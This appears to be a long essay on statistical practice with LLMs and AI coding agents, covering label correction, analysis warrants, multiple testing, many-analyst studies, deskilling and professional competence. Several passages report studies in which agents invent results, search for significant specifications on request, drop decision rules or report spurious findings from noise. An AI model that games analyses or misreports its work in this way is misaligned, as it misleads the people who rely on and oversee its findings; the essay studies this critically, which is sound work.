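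The sample of comments that people label has to be random, or at least each comment's chance of selection has to be known. If people label only the comments with the LLM's lowest confidence scores, they will find a higher error rate than in the rest, and the correction will be too large. The actuary who had two nurses read 1,000 case notes could use their labels to correct her reserve only if she had picked the notes at random.

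### Limits of the correction

A poor LLM can make the estimate less precise. If the LLM in the example had 15% false positives and 9% false negatives, the corrected estimate would still be 24%, but its interval would be about 20% to 28.5%, slightly wider than with the hand labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes this danger and adds that prediction quality usually varies by kind of case. An LLM might label English comments well and Portuguese ones badly, so adding thousands of Portuguese labels could make the result less precise even though the English labels are excellent. The paper therefore proposes selecting which predictions to use. *Beyond Hard Labels* suggests keeping the LLM's probabilities, so that a comment with a 55% chance of being a complaint doesn't count the same as one with a 98% chance.

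Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections, design-based supervised learning and a related method that also estimates how far to trust the LLM. With as few as 100 hand labels, the second method reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and LLM labels without correction. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 hand labels and no LLM had the lowest overall risk on average, but it was still about 20%.

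This makes the corrections look worse than they are. The uncorrected analyses found more real differences partly because their intervals were too narrow, which also led them to report false ones. Still, the result shows why an analyst who has the budget for only 1,000 hand labels should work out whether those labels alone would answer her question before she adds an LLM.

The correction also carries over any mistakes in the hand labels, and with famous people it is easy to label from outside knowledge instead of the text. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that LLMs sometimes do this, labelling a text with memorised facts about a person that the text does not contain. If the analyst wants to know how often news articles mention a politician's party, an LLM may supply the right party for an article that never mentions it. Checking the LLM's labels against a list of politicians and their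 parties would not reveal the error. The people who label the sample therefore have to use only the text, as the LLM was supposed to.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these checks need a known outcome, a sample that represents the cases in question, and conditions that stay the same between checking and use. The last requirement is easy to forget with a supplier's LLM, because people have to label a new sample after every update.

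Sometimes the outcome is missing because of the decision itself. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can check its model only on the applicants it approved. It could lend to a small random share of those just below the cut-off and record whether they repay. This would cost money, but it would give the bank evidence about applicants it normally turns away. The bank's statistician can at least take responsibility for proposing the test.

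Sometimes there is no agreed right answer, as when an analyst asks an LLM for the main themes in a set of comments. She can have two people sort a sample independently and report how often the LLM agrees with them, as long as she calls this agreement and not accuracy. She can also report the results from every reasonable combination of model and prompt, as Baumann and colleagues suggest. If the share of comments about delivery ranges from 22% to 35%, readers can see that it depends on the choice of model and prompt. A narrow range is less informative because the models may all make the same mistake.

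She can also limit her claims to what her records support, for example that the LLM put 30% of the comments under delivery. If she says instead that 30% of customers are unhappy with delivery, she is making a claim about customers, and without a checked sample she can't estimate how wrong it might be.

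## Answering for an analysis that an AI system carried out

The gap between what a record supports and what an analyst claims can widen when an AI agent does the whole analysis. A colleague brings Gorst-Rasmussen a finished AI analysis and wants to know whether they can state its finding. Gorst-Rasmussen did not help frame the question and does not know how many other ways of dividing the data were tried before this one.

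Suppose a manager at the hospital asks an agent whether the ward's follow-up calls work. The agent reports that patients over 75 who got a call came back within thirty days 6 percentage points less often than patients with similar scores who got none (*p* = 0.03), and advises readers to interpret this subgroup result with care. The statistician can rerun the code in a minute and get the same 6 points, but she still can't confirm that the calls work, because she doesn't know what the call log leaves out or how many other groups the agent looked at first.

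### Output, procedure and warrant

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, distinguish three things that analysts often confuse. An *output* is a number, model, label, chart or narrative. A *procedure* is the rule that turns the available information into the output. A *warrant* consists of the reasons why, and the conditions under which, the output supports a particular claim or action. They take the word from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used it for the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Rerunning the agent's code confirms that the procedure produces the output, but not that the output supports the claim or action.

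They define a statistical warrant as a specification with ten components, *W* = (*Q*, *S*, *d*, *τ*, *A*, *δ*, *U*, *V*, *L*, *G*). For the manager's finding, it might look like this:

| Component | In the follow-up call analysis |
|---|---|
| *Q*, the question | Do follow-up calls keep patients out of hospital? |
| *S*, the admissible states | Every account of the patients and the calls that fits what doctors already know |
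| *d*, design and provenance | The ward's call log, joined to the admission records |
| *τ*, the target | The difference in thirty-day returns if the ward rang all patients over 75, compared with none |
| *A*, the assumptions | Among patients with similar scores, who got a call was a matter of chance |
| *δ*, the procedure | The agent's code, from joining the files to the final regression |
| *U*, the uncertainty | The interval around 6 points, and whatever it omits |
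| *V*, the validation | The same comparison on next quarter's patients |
| *L*, the loss | Nurses' time against the harm of a missed return |
| *G*, governance | Who answers for the finding and can withdraw it |

The manager supplied the question, and the agent supplied the procedure and part of the uncertainty. Quite possibly nobody has thought about the rest. Sosa and Betancourt accept that components of an analysis may be uncertain or disputed, but want them explicit enough for others to see what the analyst is claiming, why the data are relevant to that claim and how it could fail.

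The problem here is in the call log. If nurses log a call only when someone answers, patients who were too ill to reach the phone or already back in hospital count as not having been called. The calls would then appear protective even if they had no effect.

Agents can also answer an easier question than the one the user asked. Sosa and Betancourt call this *target substitution*. An AI system asked whether a treatment reduces deaths may fit a model that predicts deaths and report the coefficient for treatment, which may not be the effect of giving the treatment. If asked who should receive a treatment, it may name the patients at highest risk, who may not be the ones the treatment would help most. Both answers read well, so the statistician has to compare the target in the code with the question in the manager's email.

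Governance fits less well than the other components of a warrant. Whether the data support a claim about phone calls does not depend on who would have to answer for the claim, and an anonymous analyst can produce a sound result. Sosa and Betancourt also want a warrant to cover decisions, and governance makes more sense there, because acting on a finding requires someone who can stop the action if it goes wrong.

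### What more computing cannot settle

Sosa and Betancourt use an elementary theorem about *identification* to explain why even a more capable agent can't be relied on to fill in the missing components itself. A target is identified if it has the same value in any two states of the world that would produce the same distribution of data. If it has different values in two such states, no estimation method can be relied on to find the right value in both, however much data of the same kind it receives.

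Their illustration is a survey of how common a disease is, using an imperfect test. Suppose 20% of 10,000 people test positive. The share of positives depends on the prevalence *p*, the sensitivity and the specificity:

share positive = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% |
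|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,765 | 769 |
| Correct positives | 1,588 | 615 |
| False positives | 412 | 1,385 |
| All positives | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Prevalence | 17.6% | 7.7% |

The test results are the same in both columns, so the analyst cannot use them to determine which column she is in. The theorem can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some method's estimate converged to the true value in both cases as the data grew. The probability that the estimate falls within 4 percentage points of 17.6% would approach 1 in the first case, and the probability that it falls within 4 points of 7.7% would approach 1 in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimate does too, and both probabilities would have to approach 1 under that one distribution. This is impossible because the two ranges do not overlap, so their probabilities cannot add up to more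 than 1.

More data can make matters worse. With a million test results, an agent that assumed the first column would report a prevalence of 17.6%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. If the second column were true, that estimate would be wrong by about ten percentage points.

The analyst needs information from another source. She could run the test on people whose disease status doctors have already established, or report a range from 7.7% to 17.6% if she thinks these are the extremes. An AI agent could search for the manufacturer's figures, but someone would still have to judge whether a test tried on very sick patients performs as well on the general public. The theorem limits human and AI analysts equally, so it is a reason to ask both the same questions, not to prefer human analysts.

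An agent could also ask the user questions. Zhu suggests asking about things the user knows, such as whether the same person can appear twice in the file, instead of whether the observations are independent. At the hospital, the agent would do better to ask "Does the log include calls that nobody answered?" than to run a fifth regression. Zhu has built an add-on that guides an agent through consulting the user on causal questions, but has not yet evaluated how well it works.

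### How many analyses came before this one

Even with a perfect call log, the statistician can conclude little from the manager's *p*-value of 0.03 without knowing what else the agent tried. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of producing a *p*-value below 0.05. For *m* independent analyses, the chance of at least one such *p*-value is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 64% for 20 analyses and 99.4% for 100. Analyses of one dataset usually overlap, which tends to lower these figures, but seldom to 5%.

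Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. The manager's result implies a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the agent made 20 independent comparisons of that precision and the calls did nothing, the most favourable one would show a benefit of about 5 points on average, close to the 6 the agent reported. Sosa and Betancourt cite a general limit on this bias, σ√(2*I*), where σ measures the noise in each estimate and *I* measures how much the choice of analysis depends on the data. If the analyst chose the analysis in advance, both *I* and the bias are zero. For a choice among 20 analyses, *I* is at most the natural logarithm of 20, so the bias is at most about 2.4 standard errors.

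The number of analyses the AI system ran is therefore part of how it produced the output. A practitioner who understands every line of the final script but doesn't know about nineteen other analyses lacks knowledge that the American Statistical Association's sentence on understanding ought to cover.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, shows how easily this happens. He gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a file on 100 people that was actually random noise, and asked for interesting patterns. Within minutes it reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (*p* = 0.019). The agent corrected for the roughly 25 tests it had run, and withdrew the finding, only after Kucharski questioned it. With 25 independent tests on noise, the chance of at least one *p*-value that small is about 38%. The manager at the hospital would not have known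 to ask for the correction.

### Many agents, one dataset

Human experts also disagree about the same data. When 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence and nine did not. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a stock market, their estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). Experiments like these take months to organise with human teams but hours with agents. They also matter more now, because 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly use coding agents, according to a finding cited in *Inference after coding agents* (2026).

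Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four LLMs to run 4,946 analyses of the soccer data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and US election surveys. They told the LLMs exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate LLM audited each run and rejected a third of them, some for invented results. On the election data, the estimates from runs that passed still ranged from negative to positive.

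They also varied the instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher on the election data, and 66 points higher on the programming trial, under the instruction that openly encouraged *p*-hacking (searching for a significant result) than under the most sceptical one. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the *p*-hacking instruction, compared with 23% under a neutral one. Excluding these runs reduced the effect but did not remove it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, so it may have missed some of the same problems that they did.

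Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that an instruction can change an agent's conclusion without much changing its estimates. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already tested on the same data. With neutral instructions, most of the agents' estimates were not significantly different from zero, as in the human study. An instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed much the same. Claude Code mostly left out the rule for reaching a verdict from the estimates, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20.

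Agents differ in whether they search for support when asked. Gorst-Rasmussen writes that a model follows the prompt, whereas a good professional follows the standards of the profession in technical matters. To support the claim about models, he cites a controlled experiment by Jank and colleagues (2026), *Can AI replace the statistician?* The results for Claude Code fit his description, but those for Codex fit it less well.

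Studies disagree on whether a user's opinions affect the analysis when the user makes no improper request. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that opinions did change the estimates. They gave each Claude Code agent a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. On the immigration question, the gap between the two camps' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Some of the agents' gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

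The two studies may disagree because their designs differ. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looked at the results as it went, and then had to report one of the hundred. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they explored, and widened again when each agent picked its final model. Two agents with opposite beliefs got similar negative estimates early on. One treated its estimate as evidence against immigration, and the other as a sign of differences between countries that it should adjust for, which is a legitimate reason to try another model. Alizadeh and colleagues instead looked at all the estimates from each run, so the choice of a single model had less influence. The hospital manager is in the position that Miao and colleagues studied, because he has one estimate and can't see the others.

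Other evidence is more favorable to agents. The abstract of a study by Serafin Grundl, posted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), reports that agents and economists got similar median estimates of the same causal effects, and that the economists' estimates included more extreme values. AI reviewers also ranked the agents' work above the economists', though a ranking by human reviewers would be more persuasive. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, repeated an experiment involving 164 human teams and found that the AI results were distributed differently. Closer agreement among agents is hard to interpret because it could mean that they avoid careless mistakes, or that they all make the same choice where people would differ.

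### Replaying the agent

Agents have one advantage over human analysts in that a statistician can run them again. *Inference after coding agents* proposes resetting an agent and replaying it on resampled versions of the data, to detect the effect of its search and correct for it. At the hospital, the statistician could try a rough version of this by shuffling the record of who got a call among patients with similar scores, which removes any real effect of the calls. She would then give the shuffled file to the same agent with the same prompt. If the agent reports a significant benefit in some subgroup in 80 of 200 such replays, she knows that it often finds *p*-values below 0.05 when the calls have no effect.

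Each analysis in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At those rates, 200 replays would cost $336 and take 50 hours of running time, which she could spread over several machines. Anyone could also buy 20 attempts at a significant result for about $34.

Miao and colleagues propose a related measure, the *m-value*. It measures how often other plausible analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme, whereas a *p*-value measures how often new data would do so under the same analysis. They estimate the m-value by having agents carry out and record many analyses. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the results that human teams reported were among the most extreme 5% of the range, more than one would expect if the teams had picked their analyses without regard to the results.

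An extreme result is not necessarily wrong. If one analyst in fifty noticed that the hospital's log omits unanswered calls and allowed for it, her estimate might be far from the other forty-nine and closer to the truth. Replays would not reveal a flaw in the log either, since they test only for selection by the agent. If the manager asked the agent three times and brought the version he liked best, replaying the third conversation would also not reproduce his choice.

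### Signing off at the end

Many organisations would ask the statistician to review the report and sign it. Gorst-Rasmussen objects to this because of caveats like the agent's warning about the subgroup result. When a statistician writes such a warning, it expresses a professional judgment. In his example, nobody planned the subgroups in advance, there were eleven of them, and the test for differences between them had too little power. (With eleven independent tests and no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%.) An agent can write the same warning because reports of this kind usually contain one. To defend it, the statistician has to rerun enough of the analysis to reconstruct the judgment behind it, and Gorst-Rasmussen says this uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. If she signs without doing so, she is in the moral crumple zone and would take the blame for the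 agent's errors.

He is probably too pessimistic about some of the work. If the agent kept a log, someone can count the subgroups in minutes without rewriting the code. Reconstruction takes longest when the answer is not in the files, as when she has to phone the ward to ask how nurses record unanswered calls. But she would have made that phone call if she had done the analysis herself, so the agent saves her that time only if she skips the call.

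Careful reading of the final report does not show how an analysis was selected. Miao and colleagues gave 40 of their agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields, who saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error, although opposing beliefs had led the agents to opposing conclusions. For the most part, the reviewers had not missed a mistake in the methods, because each analysis was defensible and the selection had happened among analyses they never saw.

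A written account of the methods can also leave out details needed to reproduce an analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents try to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Working from the methods alone, the agents exactly matched about 1% or fewer, but with the original code they matched all of them. Neither the article nor its supplement included four choices about how to prepare the data, so a reviewer without the code would have had to guess them.

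Using AI to help with the checking has had mixed results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* describes an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings and detect coding errors. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it. The AI used was ChatGPT, and current coding agents may well do better.

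Gorst-Rasmussen would rather involve the statistician before the agent starts. At the hospital, she could spend half an hour with the manager agreeing on the main comparison, the subgroups and the result that would count as support. Afterwards she can check whether the report follows that plan. This check would have caught the verdicts in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, where the agent dropped its decision rule, and it takes much less time than reconstructing an analysis that nobody planned.

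### Treating the system as an instrument

A statistician may not have to reconstruct an analysis if the AI system that produced it is good enough. Gorst-Rasmussen accepts a comparison with thermometers, which a laboratory validates for a stated use and staff then rely on without working out the physics again. Somebody still has to decide what the AI system's intended use is and, as with his 99% figure, justify relying on the system for the case at hand.

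Testing the agent works well for routine analyses. Suppose it produces the same readmission report every month, using a fixed prompt and files with the same structure. The statistician can test it on past months, or on simulated data where she knows the answer. If it makes no errors in 300 representative tests, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. She might then check a few reports a year and rerun the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

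The comparison with a thermometer is weaker for the manager's question. A doctor can check a thermometer against the true temperature, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* points out that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification, so nobody can say that an agent gets 99% of them right. Unlike a thermometer's reading, an agent's answer can also depend on what the user hopes to see, so the statistician would have to validate the agent with the prompts people really give it, including leading ones. She also cannot test how the agent handles gaps in a call log if nobody has noticed them.

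In the meantime, she can use Gorst-Rasmussen's distinction between kinds of claims to decide what to tell the manager. For exploratory work, he asks only that the analyst be open about how the conclusion arose and what other conclusions are plausible. The manager could therefore say that in last year's records, patients over 75 with a logged call came back less often, that the agent found this after looking at eleven groups, and that the log may omit unanswered calls. The manager should not yet say that the calls work.

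She should also find out how other people will use the sentence. Gorst-Rasmussen gives the example of an exploratory analysis in an early drug trial that later becomes the reason for the dose used throughout a development programme. At the hospital, "came back less often" could become "calls prevent readmissions" in a budget proposal by spring, and the ward might stop ringing patients under 75.

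## Competence and keeping it current

The statistician found the weak points in the manager's analysis because she knew how selection distorts results and thought to ask how nurses fill in the call log. She needed to know very little about the agent. *Competence* is the knowledge and skill needed to do a task to the profession's standard, so a person can be competent for one task but not another. The same statistician can test a readmission score, but she would need a psychiatrist's help to judge whether an LLM's summaries of psychiatric notes leave out anything important.

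A credential is evidence of competence only in the kind of work its holder showed she could do, and only as of the date she showed it. Familiarity with a tool is weaker evidence, because an analyst can use a coding agent every day and still not know that testing eleven subgroups makes a false positive more likely.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 trial that tested both what people could do with ChatGPT and what they knew without it. The researchers randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to a short training in either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, or ordinary search and help sites. The consultants then attempted data science tasks beyond their usual skills, and the researchers compared their scores with those of 44 data scientists who worked without AI. On the coding task, the ChatGPT group came within 14 percentage points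 of the data scientists, while the control group was 63 points behind. On the statistics task, the gaps were 12 and 32 points. But when both groups later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group did no better than the control group, and it was worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve.

One could reply that these consultants were competent as long as they had the tool. Few statisticians could fit a large regression without a computer, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The difference is that a statistician can usually tell when the computer's answer is absurd, and can defend the choice of regression to somebody who objects. The profession's standard includes both of these, and the consultants had not learned to do either. (Only 487 of the 986 consultants finished the trial, and its authors include employees of the consultancy and of OpenAI.)

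### Declining work or learning to do it

Under clause 2.6 of the ACM's code of ethics, computing professionals should work only in their areas of competence. They judge an assignment before accepting it, and if they discover at any point that they lack the expertise, they must tell the employer or client, who can then give them time to learn, find somebody else or drop the project. It is useful that this duty continues during the work, because people often discover what they don't know halfway through. An analyst might agree to sort customer comments with an LLM and only later find that a third of them are in Portuguese, which she can't read.

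Law, a licensed profession, offers a comparison. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. According to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, lawyers must either have a "reasonable understanding" of the technology or draw on the expertise of others who do, and they must keep up as it changes.

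The duty is much more practical because statisticians are allowed to rely on other people's expertise. A statistician doesn't have to study every model if a colleague already has, but she needs to know enough to ask good questions, such as whether the tests included notes like hers. This doesn't work if everyone on the team assumes that someone else has studied the model.

The ABA also speculates that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently. Something similar could happen in statistics. If agents become reliable at finding coding errors, an analyst who refuses to have one check her script may find it hard to explain an error that the agent would have caught.

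Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the opinion does not bind lawyers. However, states have their own binding rules on competence, most of them modelled on the ABA's. A lawyer who breaks these rules can lose the right to practise, whereas the most the ACM can do is expel a member.

### What goes out of date and what does not

Much of what a practitioner knows about a particular model stays true for only a few months, but the knowledge she uses to check the model lasts much longer.

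| Ages quickly | Lasts |
|---|---|
| Whether the current version understands medical abbreviations | How to draw a sample of notes that would show this |
| The default temperature | How to measure variation between identical runs |
| The price of labelling another 10,000 comments | Whether more labels would reduce the uncertainty |
| A known tendency to agree with the user | How to design a comparison that would reveal it |
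| Which analyses an agent can complete unaided | Whether the data can identify the target at all |

In spring 2024, Wiles and colleagues set data science tasks that GPT-4 could not solve without human help at several steps. By 2026, in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, Claude Code finished a whole analysis in about 15 minutes. The tasks were different, so comparing these results does not measure progress, but an analyst who last looked closely at these tools in 2024 would badly misjudge what a colleague could have delegated to them.

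Professionals can reasonably be expected to stay current on the models they rely on, for the tasks they use them for, because nobody with a full-time job can follow every new model. For example, an actuary who labels injury claims with an LLM can ignore most product launches. When her model changes, she should read the supplier's notice and then test the new version on claim notes for which she already has the correct labels.

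Her information about the model was out of date within a day of the update. Suppose she replaces it by testing both versions on 200 notes that she keeps, already labelled by nurses. The old version gets 180 right and the new one gets 172. The new version is wrong on 14 notes that the old one got right, and right on 6 that the old one got wrong. By a test that statisticians have known since the 1940s, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the two versions were equally good. This gives her a reason to label more notes, but not much evidence yet that the update made the model worse.

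The work might take her a few hours for each update, plus about an hour a month to compare notes with colleagues. Her employer has to provide this time. If it won't, she can at least state in her reports which version she tested and that nobody has tested the current one.

### Evidence that professionals lose skills

Using AI might also make a practitioner less competent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced with 648 that doctors performed without it afterwards. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from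 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

The researchers did not assign the AI at random, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from other changes over time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. One alternative explanation is workload, since the centres performed far more colonoscopies in total after they introduced the AI, and tired doctors miss more. Doctors may also have used the AI on some kinds of patient more than others, which would change the mix of patients they examined without it.

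The interval is probably too narrow as well. It is almost exactly the interval you get by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, although far fewer doctors carried them out. The formula does not account for the possibility that a few of those doctors performed poorly that quarter.

Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite, and the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. The Polish study is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance in other settings, but it does not establish that AI made these doctors worse.

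### Experiments on people learning with AI

Experiments on programmers are better designed but mostly address the different question of whether people fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave a random half of 52 programmers an assistant based on GPT-4o. All 52 had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them, and then took a quiz on it without AI.

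The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01), and did not finish significantly faster. (The paper and Anthropic's summary both give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn.

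Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven participants asked it only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the seven may have been keener to learn. The researchers also paid everyone a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to stop and study.

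More than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience. An experienced statistician who uses an agent to try an unfamiliar method is in much the same position.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand their own finished work. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group produced more accurate code in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their code. Both groups then had to extend their code using only the chatbot, and the agent group's better starting code gave them little advantage. The study had no group without AI, so it compares two kinds of AI help.

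Weaker students who used the agent submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students, but they understood it less. For an employer, this is the most worrying finding. If the same happens with data analysis, a head of department who judges analysts by their finished reports will no longer be able to tell who is competent.

Other experiments give mixed results. Participants in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) who had AI help with fraction problems did worse and gave up sooner once the help was removed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), using AI did not detectably harm the answers participants gave without it immediately afterwards, although those answers concerned the same task. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) predicted that unaided performance would fall but did not confirm this. The estimated odds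 of a correct answer were 20% lower after AI use, but the interval ran from 58% lower to 51% higher, so the result is compatible with either serious harm or a useful gain.

At least one trial found that AI helped. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an assistant, which raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. This fits what Shen and Tamkin found among programmers, but in both studies the participants chose how to use the AI.

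### What carries over to statistical work

None of these studies followed experienced statisticians over several years, so we don't know how much skill they lose. The study closest in subject is *Beyond Access*, for which Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) ran a four-week probability and statistics course in Tehran. Some students practised without an LLM, some used one freely, and some first learned to ask it for hints and reasoning instead of answers. Students who used it as guided tended to do better on quizzes without help. But the analysis covers only 37 students, and the researchers regrouped four of the original participants according to how they had used the LLM, so the better quiz results may reflect the kind of student who follows advice.

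The finding about debugging probably carries over best. Supervising an agent is largely a matter of noticing errors, such as a join that has duplicated half the patients, and people seem to learn this by dealing with errors themselves. The colonoscopy result carries over less easily, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a fast visual skill, whereas a statistician checking whether a call log is complete has time to think and look things up.

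Losing the ability to check an AI's work may be riskier for statisticians than for programmers. A programmer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could verify how it behaved but not the code underneath. Checking behavior gives a programmer some protection, because a broken website usually looks broken. But a biased estimate looks the same as an unbiased one, so an analyst who can no longer check an agent's reasoning may get no warning. In the same study's survey, 64% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge of using AI, though this measures concern about losing skills rather than actual loss.

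Software does not flag a bad assumption, so doing an analysis by hand teaches less than one might hope. Much of what statisticians learn comes from plotting raw data and from colleagues who ask awkward questions. A department could preserve this learning with little effort by having each analyst do one real analysis a quarter without an agent, then give the same question to an agent and discuss the differences with a colleague. The exercise would also test the agent regularly, which is useful even if the worry about lost skills is exaggerated.

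### Credentials and continuing development

Professional bodies mainly try to ensure competence through credentials. In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society awards the title of Chartered Statistician based on qualifications and professional experience, and it encourages members to continue their professional development. The Alliance for Data Science Professionals, which the society set up with other British bodies including BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, certifies data scientists against a shared standard. That standard covers evaluation and reflection as well as modelling, so it is closer to the work of supervising AI. The American Statistical Association assesses a portfolio of an applicant's work before granting full accreditation, which holders renew every five years.

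A portfolio is better evidence than an exam of whether someone can handle a real problem, with a vague question and messy data. Portfolios are harder to interpret now that an AI agent can write most of a report, so an assessor could ask the applicant to explain one analysis in conversation and say what she would change if the data had been different.

Five years is a reasonable interval for checking lasting knowledge but far too long for knowledge that dates quickly. A statistician accredited in October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, is only now due for renewal. Continuing professional development is supposed to fill the gap, but professional bodies often count it in hours, and a day at a conference is little evidence that someone can test the model she uses. It would be better to let members count a dated check of a model they use, along with what they changed as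 a result.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

European law places a duty on the employer instead. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the article in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

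The legislators explained that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They have a point, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails doesn't need what a hospital needs. But under the old article, organisations already had to take account of people's training and the context in which they used the system, so a bakery could have complied by doing very little.

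The phrase "to their best extent" was never a guarantee, so in that respect the change is smaller than it looks. Losing the word "sufficient" matters more. Under the old text, a hospital statistician could argue that a one-hour webinar had not given ward staff a sufficient understanding of the readmission score. The new text lets the hospital answer that the webinar supported the development of literacy. The statistician can still point out that the measures have to take into account the context and the patients concerned, which a general webinar may not do.

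The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and these may matter more than the article itself. But even a demanding literacy requirement would not ensure professional competence. The person who chooses a score's threshold needs to know much more than a nurse who needs only enough literacy to use the score sensibly.

### An occupation anyone may enter

Credentials can't enforce the duty on people who don't have them. Those people may need it most, since the ones who apply for credentials are likely to be more careful. Anyone can call themselves a data scientist, and the American Statistical Association's definition of a practitioner extends well beyond people with that title.

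This is correct about enforcement, and licensing isn't a realistic alternative. A licence for everyone covered by that definition would be needed in a large share of the country's offices, and a licence for a narrower group would leave out people like the marketing analyst who sorts comments with an LLM. Licensing also doesn't prevent incompetent use of AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two licensed lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

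The court that received the brief imposed the fine, which suggests that competence is better enforced by whoever receives the work. Recipients of statistical work can set conditions on it, whatever the author's title. Drug regulators already do something like this. Under ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, an appropriately qualified and experienced statistician should take responsibility for the statistical work. A drug company can employ whomever it likes, but it has to satisfy the regulator to sell the drug.

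Credentials are useful in such an arrangement because they save the recipient some checking, but they are less useful to a small client who has never heard of them. That client could instead test a prospective analyst by giving her an AI-written analysis with one serious planted error and half an hour to review it without her tools, then asking whether she would sign it.

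## Records that let others reconstruct an output

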